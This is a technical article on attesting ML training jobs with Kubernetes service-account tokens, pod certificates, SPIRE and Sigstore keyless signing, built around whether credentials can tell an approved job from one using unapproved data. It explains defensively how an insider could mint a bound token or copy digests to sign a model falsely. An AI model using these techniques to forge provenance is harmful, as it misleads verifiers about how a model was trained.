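# Workload Identity and Keyless Signing for Attesting Training Jobs

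## Identity, signature and job specification in a training cluster

Workload identity is a name that a computing platform gives to running software, together with a credential that proves the name. It replaces a password or key stored with the program. Somebody has to install and replace a stored secret, and a thief who copies it can impersonate the program. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the industry practice, in which the platform that runs the software vouches for it and gives it a signed, usually short-lived credential.

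A job that trains a machine-learning model can use such a credential to sign the model it produces. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a tool for this, and its paper *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training pipeline sign its models by default. The job presents an identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log, and anyone can later check that the model file has not changed and see which identity signed it. This is usually called keyless signing because the job creates a key, uses it and discards it, so nobody has to keep one.

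A training job starts from a job specification (spec), the document in which a user sets the images, commands, arguments, environment, volumes and number of workers. If the credential names only the account the job ran under, every job under that account signs with the same name, whatever its spec, so the name does not show how the model was made. Sigstore's developers list trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

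### Hashes, signatures and tokens

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and if the function is sound, it is impractical to find two files with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The owner of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed exactly that message, but not that the message is true. A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, that shows whose public key it is by linking the key to a name, and sets an expiry date.

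A signed token contains named fields, called claims, which typically include the issuer, the subject (who or what the token is about), the audience (who should accept it) and an expiry time. The usual format is the JSON Web Token. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use until they expire. OpenID Connect is a standard under which a token issuer publishes its public keys on the web, so that a service with no other link to the issuer can check its tokens. This lets a workload exchange a token from one issuer for a credential from another. In the general pattern that Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho describe, a workload presents its platform's token to an outside identity provider, which checks it and issues its own credential. Sigstore exchanges a token for a certificate in the same way. Unless the provider looks something up elsewhere, the new credential can carry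 only the information about the job that the platform put in the original token.

### How one training job becomes many pods

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers (programs packed into images along with the files they need) across many machines. Each machine is called a node and runs an agent, the kubelet, that starts and stops the work there. The unit of work is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together on one node. A control plane manages the nodes. Its API server receives requests and stores objects, and programs called controllers act on them. Namespaces group a cluster's objects, often by team.

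A service account is an account for software rather than people. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, each one belongs to a single namespace, and a pod uses the account named in its specification. Kubernetes places a short-lived token for that account in the pod's file system and renews it automatically. Any number of pods can share an account.

For work that runs to completion, the user submits an object called a Job. Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains that its main part is a pod template, which has the same fields as a pod. The Job also specifies how many pods may run at once (parallelism) and how many must finish successfully (completions). In Indexed mode, each pod also gets a number, counting from zero, which the training code can read to determine its share of the work.

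The API server first checks who sent the request and whether that user may create Jobs. The request then passes through admission control, a set of checks and changes that Kubernetes applies before it stores an object. Mutating controllers, which may edit the object, run before validating controllers, which may only accept or reject it. A single rejection stops the request. Once the Job is stored, the Job controller creates the pods. Each pod is a new object that also goes through admission control, so a mutating controller can change the pods even if it left the Job unchanged. The scheduler then picks a node for each pod, and the kubelet on that node obtains the service-account token and starts the containers.

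The stored Job is therefore rarely identical to the text that the user wrote. In Kubernetes' example of a Job that computes π, the user's file is about a dozen lines long, and the stored version adds a completion mode, a DNS policy, a scheduler name and a 30-second grace period for shutdown, among other things. The file and the stored object would have different hashes even though nobody has tampered with either.

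Pods are also less permanent than the Job. When one fails, the controller starts another after a delay that begins at 10 seconds and doubles with each failure, up to six minutes. By default it marks the Job as failed after six retries, so a long run on many machines would probably need a higher limit. Rarely, two pods run for the same index at once. A month-long run with 64 workers may therefore involve many more than 64 pods, and a credential that names one pod identifies only a small part of the run.

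The workers also depend on one another. Kubernetes' *KEP-2214*, a design proposal for Indexed Jobs, distinguishes "embarrassingly parallel" work, in which pods do not depend on one another, from tightly coupled work, in which they must communicate to make progress. Large training runs are normally tightly coupled because the workers keep combining their updates to one shared model, so a single corrupted worker can affect the final weights.

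### Job A and Job B

An example training job runs 64 pods for 30 days in the `pretrain` namespace under the `trainer` service account. The spec below adapts an eight-worker example from the Kubernetes documentation.

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: pretrain-run
  namespace: pretrain
spec:
  parallelism: 64
  completions: 64
  completionMode: Indexed
  template:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: trainer
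      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.example/trainer@sha256:4c1f...
        args: ["--dataset=/data/approved"]  # Job B: /data/other
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 1
```

A reviewer has approved Job A, which runs this document as it stands. Job B has the same image, account, namespace and name, but its dataset argument points to data that nobody approved. A verifier has a copy of Job A's spec and receives a model with a signature and a credential. The verifier must be able to tell which of the two jobs produced the model. A mechanism that would yield the same evidence for both jobs fails this test, even if its cryptography is strong.

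### Provenance statements and their signers

A provenance statement is a signed record of what produced an artifact, from which inputs and on which platform. One established format is from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering between source code and user. SLSA describes software builds, but its description also fits a training job well. An untrusted user, the tenant, requests a build by setting external parameters. The platform's control plane reads them, prepares an environment and starts the build, and the tenant's steps then run inside that environment. For the run above, the external parameters are the contents of the spec and the output is the model. The environment is all 64 pods, because SLSA includes every machine or container that runs steps of a distributed build.

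The resulting statement identifies the output by its digest, names the builder, and lists the external parameters and any files fetched by the build that the platform can identify. In SLSA, the builder field stands for all the software, hardware and people that a reader has to trust for the record to be correct.

The signature on such a statement shows only who made it, as SLSA's *Software attestations* makes explicit. Suppose the training code writes the statement and signs it with the credential in its pod. Job B's code can then copy Job A's spec into the parameters field, and the signature will still verify. The verifier learns only that something running as `trainer` made the claim. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* includes a case of this kind, in which the platform generates provenance on a worker machine that the adversary controls.

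For this reason, SLSA requires the control plane to generate the provenance from Build Level 2 upwards, although the tenant may still supply the output's digest. At Build Level 3, the signing key must also be inaccessible to the environment that runs the tenant's steps, and the provenance must list every external parameter. SLSA treats these parameters as untrusted, so someone must compare them with expected values. It also directs consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. Without a copy of Job A's spec, a consumer can't tell from an accurate, correctly signed record of Job B that the wrong job ran.

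SLSA also defines the adversary's goal, which amounts to the A-or-B test. If a build with parameters P produces an output with hash X, and a build with parameters P′ produces one with hash Y, the adversary wants a provenance statement that P produced Y. If P is Job A's spec and P′ is Job B's, the forged statement presents a model trained on unapproved data as the product of the approved job.

The word "attestation" causes trouble here. For SLSA it means an authenticated statement about an artifact, and a provenance statement is one example. SPIRE, a system that issues identities to software, uses the word for an inspection. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes it, SPIRE first verifies the machine and then examines a process on it to settle the question "Who is this process?" before it releases a credential. This second step is workload attestation. It looks at a live process before any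 signing happens, whereas a provenance statement describes a finished file. A process can pass workload attestation quite properly and then sign a false provenance statement. (Remote attestation, in which hardware reports what software a machine has loaded, is something else again.)

### Five facts a credential might establish

Readers can easily read more into a credential than it contains, because "this came from our training job" can mean several things. The table separates these meanings for the running example.

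| Fact | What the verifier would learn | Does it separate A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Which account | `trainer` in namespace `pretrain` | No, both jobs use it |
| Which machine | The node on which a pod ran | No, either job could land there |
| Which run | The unique ID that Kubernetes gave the stored Job | Only with a reliable record of that Job's spec |
| Which specification was submitted | The spec, or a digest of it | Yes |
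| Which code and data the job actually used | Digests of the code that ran and the files it read | Yes, if the evidence covers the dataset |

A run ID is useful because Kubernetes assigns a different one to each submission, and the user cannot choose it as they choose the Job's name. But the ID only points to the Job, so it doesn't help the verifier if the cluster has already deleted the Job or if the only surviving record is one that the submitter could edit.

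The gap between the submitted spec and the data actually used is wider, and a better hash of the spec will not close it. Even a perfect proof that Job A was submitted does not rule out that the model was trained on Job B's data. SLSA treats external parameters as literal values and dependencies as artifacts, so the string `/data/approved` is a parameter and the files under that path are dependencies. Somebody can replace the files without changing the string. The training script could also ignore its argument or download further code after it starts. SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters at Build Level 3 but only a best effort at listing dependencies, so a provenance statement can meet the standard and still omit the training data.

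Some platforms already put details of the task into their tokens. Systems that build and test code automatically often include the repository branch, and Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that a service that ignores this claim may give an untrusted branch the same access as a protected one. In a training job, the dataset argument corresponds to the branch, and the verifier can check that argument only if a trusted component recorded it.

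### Who might lie or be compromised

The submitting user has the easiest route from A to B and doesn't need to break in to anything. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone with permission to create workloads in a namespace can use any service account there, because the pod's specification names the account. Anyone who may submit Job A can therefore submit Job B as `trainer`. The Kubernetes project advises operators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as "weak" and to use separate namespaces for work that needs different levels of trust. This user corresponds to SLSA's project maintainer, an adversary who can start new builds under the target's own identity.

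The training code may be malicious even when the user is honest, because it includes every library in the image and anything the program downloads. This code can read any credentials in the pod. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho tell implementers to assume that a flaw in an application can expose its credentials even when the platform isolates workloads correctly.

A node administrator has full control of one machine and can read the memory, files and tokens of every pod on it, or alter the training process as it runs. The Kubernetes documentation lists privileged pods and volumes that expose the node's file system as ways for others to gain the same control. The `nodes/proxy` permission, even in the version that looks read-only, gives a person access to the kubelet's interface, where they can run commands in any pod on the node while bypassing audit logging and admission control. Somebody with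 that access could change what one of Job A's 64 workers does without changing the job's spec in the cluster's records.

The cluster administrator runs the control plane. An administrator could install a mutating webhook, an outside service that edits objects during admission, and have it replace Job A's dataset argument with Job B's before the cluster stores the Job. With the signing keys, the administrator could also issue a token for a pod that never existed. Even a user who can only request tokens for service accounts can get one for `trainer` without running a training job. SLSA Build Level 3 does not cover malicious insiders at the platform, and SLSA leaves verifiers to decide which platforms they trust. That limit may be acceptable within one company. It is much less acceptable to an outside verifier when a developer trains on its own cluster, because the administrator then works for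 the developer whose claim is being checked.

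## What a Kubernetes service-account token says about a pod

Kubernetes gives every pod a service-account token unless somebody turns the feature off, so a training job has a credential before anyone installs SPIRE or Sigstore. The token identifies the service account, the pod and the node, but contains nothing from the job specification. The current Kubernetes version is v1.37, released on 26 August 2026, and v1.38 is scheduled for 16 December.

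### From the pod definition to a file

When somebody creates a pod, an admission controller in the API server checks that the pod's service account exists. If the pod names no account, the controller fills in one called `default`. The controller then adds a projected volume, a directory that Kubernetes fills with generated files, and mounts it in each container. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the directory holds a token, the certificates for verifying the cluster's API server, and the name of the pod's namespace.

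This automatic token is for calls to the API server. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho forbid its use anywhere else, because any service that received it could turn round and impersonate the workload to the platform. A job that wants to sign a model needs a second token, made out to the signing service. Job A's pod template can request one with a few extra lines, and Job B's template has the same lines:

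```yaml
volumes:
- name: signing-token
  projected:
    sources:
    - serviceAccountToken:
        audience: sigstore
        expirationSeconds: 3600
        path: token
```

Kubernetes acts on these lines only after the scheduler has chosen a node. The kubelet on that node calls the TokenRequest API, the part of the API server that issues service-account tokens. Its request specifies the token's audience, its lifetime and the pod to bind it to. A check called node restriction rejects the request unless the pod is on the kubelet's own node. This stops a kubelet from collecting tokens for pods on other nodes, as Kubernetes (2026) explained when it announced pod certificates. The API server adds the names and unique IDs (UIDs) of the pod, account and node to the token and signs it. The kubelet writes the token to a file before the containers start.

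Tokens last an hour by default, and the consultant's guide *Kubernetes service account tokens* gives ten minutes as the shortest lifetime the API server will accept. The kubelet requests a replacement when a token has used up 80% of its lifetime or is 24 hours old, so it replaces a one-hour token about every 48 minutes. It writes the new token over the old one in the same file, which the training program has to read again. If Job A's code loaded the token at the start and tried to sign with it 30 days later, the signing service would reject the expired token.

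The automatic token can last much longer than the 3,607 seconds its volume requests. An example token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft expires 365 days after issue, and its `warnafter` claim marks the point 3,607 seconds after issue. The API server adds the extra time so that older programs that read the token only once keep working, and an administrator can switch this off. The extension applies only to tokens for the API server, so the signing token above expires after an hour.

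### The claims in Job A's token

A JSON Web Token has a short header that identifies the signing key, then the claims, then the signature. The claims are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds the token can read them. For the first worker of Job A they would look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.example.com",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer",
  "aud": ["sigstore"],
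  "iat": 1793145600,
  "nbf": 1793145600,
  "exp": 1793149200,
  "jti": "3f0c6a52-8d1e-4b7a-9c35-6e2b90d4a817",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "pretrain",
    "serviceaccount": {
      "name": "trainer",
      "uid": "b7d91e04-52c6-4f3b-8a10-e94c7d2f6385"
    },
    "pod": {
      "name": "pretrain-run-0-x7k2p",
      "uid": "61a8f3c9-0e47-4d92-b5f6-28c1d7e09a34"
    },
    "node": {
      "name": "gpu-node-17",
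      "uid": "d20e5b7f-94a3-4c18-8f6d-713ab5c8e902"
    }
  }
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, identifies the cluster and is also the web address where a verifier can look for the cluster's public keys. It is the same in every token the cluster currently issues, but other clusters may use it too. The example in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft uses `https://kubernetes.default.svc`, an address that works only from inside a cluster and that any number of clusters can share. They warn that on a platform with many tenants, each tenant could have the same issuer value.

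The subject, `sub`, combines the namespace and the service account, and the audience, `aud`, is the value from the pod template. The three times, in seconds since 1970, are when the token was issued, when it becomes valid and when it expires, an hour later. The token ID, `jti`, is a random value that changes at every renewal.

The remaining claims are specific to Kubernetes. Kubernetes gives each new object its own UID, so if somebody deletes the `trainer` account and makes another with the same name, the subject stays the same but the account's UID changes. The pod's name and UID identify the pod that the API server bound the token to. Older tokens were not bound to a pod, and according to the Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-1205*, a stolen one stayed valid as long as the service account existed. Bound tokens have been the default since v1.22.

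The token ID and the node's name and UID are more recent claims, and became stable in v1.32. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* added the node so that a service could detect a token copied to another machine. This works only if the service can compare the claim with other evidence of which machine is calling. Previously, a verifier had to fetch the pod from the API server to find the node.

The token's claims don't include the pod's image or its digest, command, arguments or environment variables, and they don't identify the Job that created the pod. The Job controller begins the pod's name with the Job's name and the worker's number, but anyone allowed to create pods can name one `pretrain-run-0-x7k2p` without a Job. The Kubernetes proposal also excluded further details about the node, such as its labels or hardware.

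Job A and Job B have the same name, so they cannot both exist in the namespace at once. Suppose that somebody deletes Job A and then submits Job B. Their first workers would receive these claims:

| Claim | Job A, first worker | Job B, first worker |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `https://cluster.example.com` | `https://cluster.example.com` |
| Subject | `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer` | `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer` |
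| Audience | `sigstore` | `sigstore` |
| Pod name | `pretrain-run-0-x7k2p` | `pretrain-run-0-m4q9d` |
| Pod UID | `61a8f3c9-…` | `c83b07de-…` |
| Node | `gpu-node-17` | Any node with a free GPU, possibly the same one |

Tokens from Job A and Job B have the same subject but never the same pod UID, because a pod belongs to only one run. Two workers of Job A also have different UIDs, so a verifier can tell from the UIDs that two tokens are for different pods, but not whether those pods belonged to the same job. To tell which pod had the approved dataset argument, the verifier also needs a trustworthy record that links the UID to a specification.

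### Checking a token offline or through the API server

For years only the API server had a standard way to check these tokens. Kubernetes' *KEP-1393* (2018), stable since v1.21, gave other verifiers one by publishing the cluster's public keys in the format OpenID Connect uses. A verifier adds `/.well-known/openid-configuration` to the issuer's address to fetch a short document that gives the location of the keys, by default `/openid/v1/jwks` on the API server. It checks the token's signature using the key whose ID matches the one in the token's header, then compares the issuer, audience and times with what it expects. It can cache the keys to avoid contacting the cluster for every token.

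By default Kubernetes lets only service accounts in the cluster read those two addresses. For an outside service to accept the tokens, an administrator has to either open the addresses to the public or copy the documents to a public web address and set that address as the cluster's issuer. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks tokens in this offline way.

An offline check shows that the cluster's key signed the claims and that the token has not expired, but not that the pod still exists. If somebody deletes the pod five minutes after the kubelet fetches a one-hour token, the token will pass offline checks for another 55 minutes.

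A service can use the TokenReview API to check whether a token's pod still exists. The service sends the whole token to the API server, which checks the signature and then looks up the service account and the pod. The token fails if the pod is gone or if a pod with the same name but a different UID has replaced it. If Kubernetes is still removing the pod, the token fails 60 seconds after the pod's deletion timestamp. Kubernetes has no separate way to revoke a token issued through TokenRequest, so an administrator has to delete the pod to revoke one, and only services that use TokenReview will detect the deletion.

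When TokenReview checks a token bound to a pod, the API server does not confirm that the node in the claims still exists. It looks for the pod object rather than a running process, so a finished pod's token can pass while the cluster still lists the pod. The reply contains the account, its groups, the token ID, and the names and UIDs of the pod and node. It omits the image and arguments, even though the API server has just looked up the pod object that contains them.

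Someone who receives a signed model a month after the training run cannot use TokenReview to check the job's token, because by then the token has expired and the pod has probably gone. TokenReview rejects a genuine token from a deleted pod just as it rejects a forged one. The token therefore has to be checked when the job signs the model, by a service with network access to the API server and permission to call it. This is practical for a signing service inside the company, but a public one would rarely have either.

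Neither method changes the result for Job A and Job B. During each run, the worker's token passes both checks.

### Who can obtain a token for the training account

A user who may create pods in `pretrain` can run one as `trainer` and read its token. Kubernetes documentation lists another way to gain a service account's identity, which is permission to create Secrets, the objects that store a cluster's passwords and keys. If a user creates a Secret of a particular type and annotates it with the account's name, the control plane adds a token that never expires. This older kind of token is not tied to a pod, so a verifier that requires an expiry time and a pod UID will reject it.

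A user who can request tokens directly, through the `create` permission on `serviceaccounts/token`, can also ask the API server to bind one to a pod that somebody else started:

```
kubectl create token trainer -n pretrain \
  --audience=sigstore \
  --bound-object-kind=Pod \
  --bound-object-name=pretrain-run-0-x7k2p
```

This prints a token in the user's terminal. Its claims have the same form as those in the token the kubelet fetched, including the pod's UID and node, but this token has never been inside the pod. The API server requires only that the pod exist and run as `trainer`. The user could wait for Job A to start, create a token on a laptop for one of the job's workers, and use it to sign a model that Job A never produced. TokenReview would also accept the token, because the pod exists and is still running.

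The pod UID in a token shows that the API server issued the token for that pod, but not that code in the pod used it. Operators can reduce the risk that something outside the pod used the token by giving very few people the token-request permission, but an outside verifier can't tell from the token whether they have restricted it.

An investigator can use the cluster's audit log to find out who requested a token. When the API server issues a token, it logs the token's ID along with the requester's identity. For Job A's worker, the requester should be the kubelet on `gpu-node-17`, so an entry with a person's name would stand out. The Kubernetes project considered putting the requester in the token itself but left the idea for a possible later proposal. The API server also logs the token's ID whenever someone uses the token to call it, but it doesn't log calls to Sigstore because they don't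 pass through it.

Tokens can also leak from a legitimate pod. Any container that mounts the volume can read the file, so a helper container that ships logs could sign as `trainer` if the template gives it the same mount. The service that receives a token could misuse it too. If a token lists two audiences, each can present it to the other, so Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend one audience per token.

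### Whether a cluster can add its own claims

The token would distinguish Job A from Job B if the API server calculated a digest of the specification and included it as a claim, but Kubernetes has no setting for this. According to Kubernetes, there is only one kind of service-account token and its claims are standard, whereas the contents of certificates can vary.

An external signer cannot add a specification digest to a service-account token. The API server normally signs tokens with a key that it loads from its own disk. *KEP-740* (2019), which became stable in Kubernetes v1.36, lets a separate program sign them instead, usually with a key in a hardware security module or a cloud provider's key service. The API server sends the finished claims to this program over a local socket. The program returns a signature and a header, which may contain only the algorithm, the key's ID and the token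 type, and the API server then assembles the token. The design is intended to keep the API server in control of the claims.

External signing protects the key. Someone who copies the API server's disk no longer gets a key that could be used to forge tokens for years, and operators can replace keys without restarting the server. It protects much less against a cluster administrator, who doesn't need to steal the key if they can send the signer any claims they like. Kubernetes relies on file permissions to stop malicious programs from obtaining tokens through the socket.

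Kubernetes' *KEP-6060* comes closer to custom claims. It adds an `attestationClaims` field to TokenRequest, where the requester lists extra claims for the API server to include. The proposal is meant only to let the API server prove its identity to admission webhooks. Many webhooks accept requests from anything that can reach them on the network, so an attacker can pose as the API server. The requester cannot invent a claim, because the API server rejects any key it doesn't recognise, and the Kubernetes project must review each new key before adding it. The only key so far restricts which group of resources a token's holder may ask a webhook about.

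In *Exception Request for Enhancement Freeze for KEP 6060*, Petersen (2026) asked the release team in June to admit the proposal late at alpha, the first and least stable of Kubernetes' three feature stages. Code for it reached Kubernetes' main branch in July. The feature is experimental at best and cannot currently carry a job digest.

A new key for job digests would also need a different kind of check. For the existing key, the API server confirms that the resource group exists and that the service account has permission to claim it. A permission check wouldn't work for digests because Jobs A and B both run under the `trainer` account. If `trainer` had permission to claim Job A's digest, Job B could claim it too. The API server would have to calculate the digest itself from an object it had stored.

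### Pod certificates

Since v1.37 Kubernetes has had a second stable kind of built-in credential, the pod certificate. *KEP-4317* (2023) describes the design. The pod definition requests a certificate in a projected volume, much as it would a token, and names the signer that should issue it. The kubelet generates a private key and creates a PodCertificateRequest, an object that contains the public key and the names and UIDs of the pod, service account and node. The API server confirms that these describe a real pod, either pending or running, on the kubelet's own node. A program called a signer controller then issues the certificate or denies the request. The pod starts only after the kubelet has written the key and certificate to the pod's file system, so the training code never runs if the request is denied.

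The main advantage of a certificate over a token is that the workload never sends its private key. It sends the certificate and a signature that proves it holds the key. A service that receives this proof cannot reuse it to impersonate the pod, as it could with a bearer token. A job could also sign its model directly with this key if verifiers trusted certificates from the cluster's signer.

However, the training code and anyone who controls the node can still read the private key. The Kubernetes design excludes keys stored in hardware security modules, so the kubelet holds the key in memory and writes it to a memory-backed volume in the pod. A thief may also be able to use the key for longer, because certificates have a default maximum lifetime of 24 hours, and a signer from outside the Kubernetes project can issue ones that last up to 91 days.

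The signer determines what the certificate contains. Kubernetes doesn't yet supply a signer for this, though the project expects to add one for SPIFFE client certificates that would serve the same purpose as today's tokens. A demonstration signer called Tinycert issues SPIFFE certificates that identify the pod's namespace and service account. Its certificates for Job A and Job B would carry the same name and lack the pod UID that distinguishes the two jobs' tokens.

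An operator who writes a signer can include more in the certificate. Pod authors can pass the signer any information they like through the request's `unverifiedUserAnnotations` field. The API server does not check the field's contents, and Kubernetes advises signers to deny requests that contain keys they do not recognise. If a signer recognised a key for the specification digest and copied its value into the certificate, Job B's author could enter Job A's digest and get a valid certificate containing it. A digest in a pod certificate is useful evidence only if the signer computes it from the cluster's own records.

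## How SPIRE decides which process receives which identity

SPIRE inspects a process before giving it an identity, so it can check details that a Kubernetes service-account token leaves out, such as the container image's digest. On Kubernetes it cannot check a container's arguments, so it can tell Job A from Job B only by identifying which run a pod belongs to. Even then, a verifier who receives the credential sees only a name, not the checks SPIRE made before issuing it.

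SPIRE is the reference implementation of SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming software and proving those names. A SPIFFE ID looks like `spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer`. Here `example.com` is the trust domain, which covers the workloads whose credentials a verifier can check against the same root keys. The operator chooses the path that follows. A workload proves its ID with a credential called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which is either an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, or a JSON Web Token.

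An operator runs one or more SPIRE servers and puts a SPIRE agent on every node. The server holds the signing keys and a list of rules called registration entries. Each entry grants one SPIFFE ID to any process that has a given set of properties, called selectors. Before workload attestation, SPIRE checks the machine in a step called node attestation.

### Node attestation

The agent and the server must verify each other's identity when they first connect. The operator normally gives the agent a copy of the server's root certificates, or a secure address to fetch them from, so the agent can recognise the real server. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes an option to skip this check, but only for testing and development, because an attacker on the network could then take control of the SPIRE installation.

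The agent must then prove which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it fetches an instance identity document, which describes the virtual machine, and sends it to the server. The server checks with Amazon that the document is genuine. It can also request details such as the machine's tags or the group of machines it belongs to, and records these as node selectors. If these checks succeed, the server gives the agent its own SPIFFE ID and SVID.

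SPIRE has similar plugins for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. On an organisation's own hardware, the agent can use a key held in a TPM, a security chip attached to the machine, if somebody has already provisioned the chip with a certificate. The key proves which machine it is but not what software the machine has started. Proving that requires hardware that measures the launch. Where no platform can identify the machine, an operator can give the agent a single-use join token.

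In a Kubernetes cluster, the agent can present a projected token for its own service account. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, recommended this over the older kind of service-account token. *Use WIF with SPIFFE*, Anthropic's guide for organisations whose software calls its Claude API, gives an example in which the agent's SPIFFE ID contains the cluster's name and the node's UID. With this method, SPIRE relies on Kubernetes to identify the node, so the identification is only as reliable as the cluster's control over who can obtain tokens for the agent's account.

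Next, the server works out which registration entries the agent may use. Every entry has a parent ID, which is usually the ID of an agent or a group of agents. The server collects the entries whose parent is this agent, adds those that match the agent's node selectors, and then adds any entries whose parent is already in the collection. It repeats the last step until it finds no more entries.

The choice of parent matters when a run spans many machines. Anthropic's example names a single agent as the parent, so its entry works on only one node. For Job A's 64 pods, it would make more sense to give all the cluster's agents a shared ID and use that as the parent. An older guide from Istio, a project that manages traffic between services, sets up such an ID with selectors for the cluster and for the agent's namespace and service account.

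The agent obtains certificates without waiting for a workload to request them. According to SPIFFE, it sends the server a signing request for each of its authorised entries and caches the resulting certificates. By default it checks for new entries every five seconds. The server may therefore sign a certificate for `trainer` before any training process has started on that node. The server doesn't inspect processes, so it relies on the agent to give each certificate to the right process.

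### Workload attestation

The training program requests its identity through a local socket, a connection point that only software on the same machine can use. It sends no password or token, because the SPIFFE standard for this interface (the Workload API) rules out direct authentication by the caller. The agent therefore has to identify the caller by other means.

The agent gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel and passes it to its workload attestor plugins. The Kubernetes plugin uses the kernel's records to find the container and pod that the process belongs to. It then fetches the list of pods on the node from the kubelet and turns the matching pod's metadata into selectors such as `k8s:ns:pretrain`. The Unix plugin can add other selectors, such as the user ID the process runs under.

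The agent then compares the observed selectors with its cached entries. An entry applies when the process has every selector the entry lists, even if the process also has others. Adding a selector to an entry can reduce the number of processes that match but never increase it.

In Vega's example, a process gets the payments service's identity only if it meets four conditions: its node is in a particular Amazon security group, its pod is in the `payments` namespace, the pod uses the `pay-svc` service account, and the container started from a particular image. The agent's node selectors determine whether the first condition is met, and the other three concern the workload.

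A process that matches several entries is entitled to all of their SPIFFE IDs. Several entries can also grant the same ID, and a process needs to match only one of them. If a strict entry and a loose entry both grant the `trainer` ID, a process that doesn't match the strict one can still get the ID by matching the loose one. To know what a SPIFFE ID means, a verifier therefore has to know every entry that grants it.

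A user with permission to create tokens for `trainer` can get a Kubernetes token for that account, but SPIRE won't issue them an SVID unless they have a process that runs on an attested node and matches an entry. Job B's submitter already has such a process, though, because Job B runs in the cluster.

### What the process receives

For an X.509-SVID, the agent returns the certificate, its private key and the trust domain's root certificates. Vega notes that the workload can sign data with the key, so the training program could sign its model directly. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the agent normally renews it halfway through. Anyone verifying the model months later would need reliable evidence that the job signed it before the certificate expired.

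For a JWT-SVID, the program must specify an audience, and it receives a signed token but no private key. SPIRE's default lifetime for these tokens is five minutes. Like Kubernetes tokens, they are bearer tokens, so Vega advises using certificates wherever possible. However, an outside service that accepts OpenID Connect tokens can also accept a JWT-SVID if the operator runs SPIRE's discovery service, which publishes the trust domain's keys on the web. Anthropic's API accepts only this kind of SVID. For Job A, the claims might be:

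```json
{
  "iss": "https://spire.example.com",
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer",
  "aud": ["sigstore"],
  "iat": 1793145600,
  "exp": 1793145900
}
```

The SPIRE token gives a verifier less information than the Kubernetes token for the same pod, because it omits the pod's UID and the node. The agent may have checked the image digest and the pod's UID before handing over the token, but the token contains no record of those checks. An operator can configure the agent to write chosen selectors to its diagnostic logs, but an outside verifier would rarely have access to them.

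The agent keeps a certificate for each entry and gives it to any process that matches, so two processes on one node can receive the same certificate and private key. If Job B starts on `gpu-node-17` soon after Job A ends, and both match the same entry, Job B's worker may get the same certificate that Job A's worker used. Nobody could then tell from the certificate which job had signed a model.

Deleting an entry does not immediately stop a workload from using its identity. The agent sends an updated list of identities to any program with an open connection, and under the SPIFFE standard the program should stop using any identity no longer listed. Malicious training code could ignore the update and keep signing until the certificate expired.

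### What the Kubernetes selectors cover

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published all the selectors that a SPIRE agent collected for one pod in its test cluster. The table groups the Kubernetes selectors by what they identify and compares the first workers of Job A and Job B. Each name takes the prefix `k8s:`.

| What it identifies | Selectors | Would Job B's worker match? |
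|---|---|---|
| Place | `ns`, `node-name` | The namespace matches, and the node may |
| Account | `sa` | Yes |
| Run | `pod-uid`, `pod-owner-uid` | No |
| Software | `container-image`, `pod-image` | Yes, both jobs use the same image |
| Number of containers | `pod-image-count`, `pod-init-image-count` | Yes |
| Names and labels | `pod-name`, `pod-owner`, `container-name`, `pod-label` | Usually, because the submitter can copy most of them |

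None of these selectors covers the command, the arguments or the environment variables, so no entry can require `--dataset=/data/approved`. The agent can distinguish the two jobs only by details that mark them as separate runs. An entry that matches Job A's worker excludes Job B's only if it contains a selector that Job B's worker lacks.

An entry could require a label containing the digest of the approved specification, but Job B's author could copy that digest into Job B's label. User-supplied fields in a pod certificate request have the same weakness. The label would be useful only if something outside the submitter's control set or checked it.

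The `container-image` selector describes the image of the container that made the request, while `pod-image` lists the images of all containers in the pod. If an entry requires only that the approved trainer image appear under `pod-image`, a different container in the same pod can get the signing identity. The agent reports each image by tag, such as `trainer:latest`, and by digest. A strict entry needs the digest because somebody can later attach the tag to a different image.

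Operators can also turn off the container selectors. According to SPIRE's code documentation on pkg.go.dev, this lets attestation succeed when the agent has identified the pod but not the container. With the selectors off, an entry that requires `container-image` would never match, and an operator might replace it with the weaker `pod-image`.

The Unix plugin can identify the program file itself, which is more specific than the container image. CNCFStack's *Agent plugin*, a copy of SPIRE's documentation, describes an option to add selectors for the program's path and SHA-256 hash. This works well for a self-contained program, but most training code is written in Python, so the program file is the Python interpreter. The hash would be the same for an approved training script, an altered one and a script that only requests an identity.

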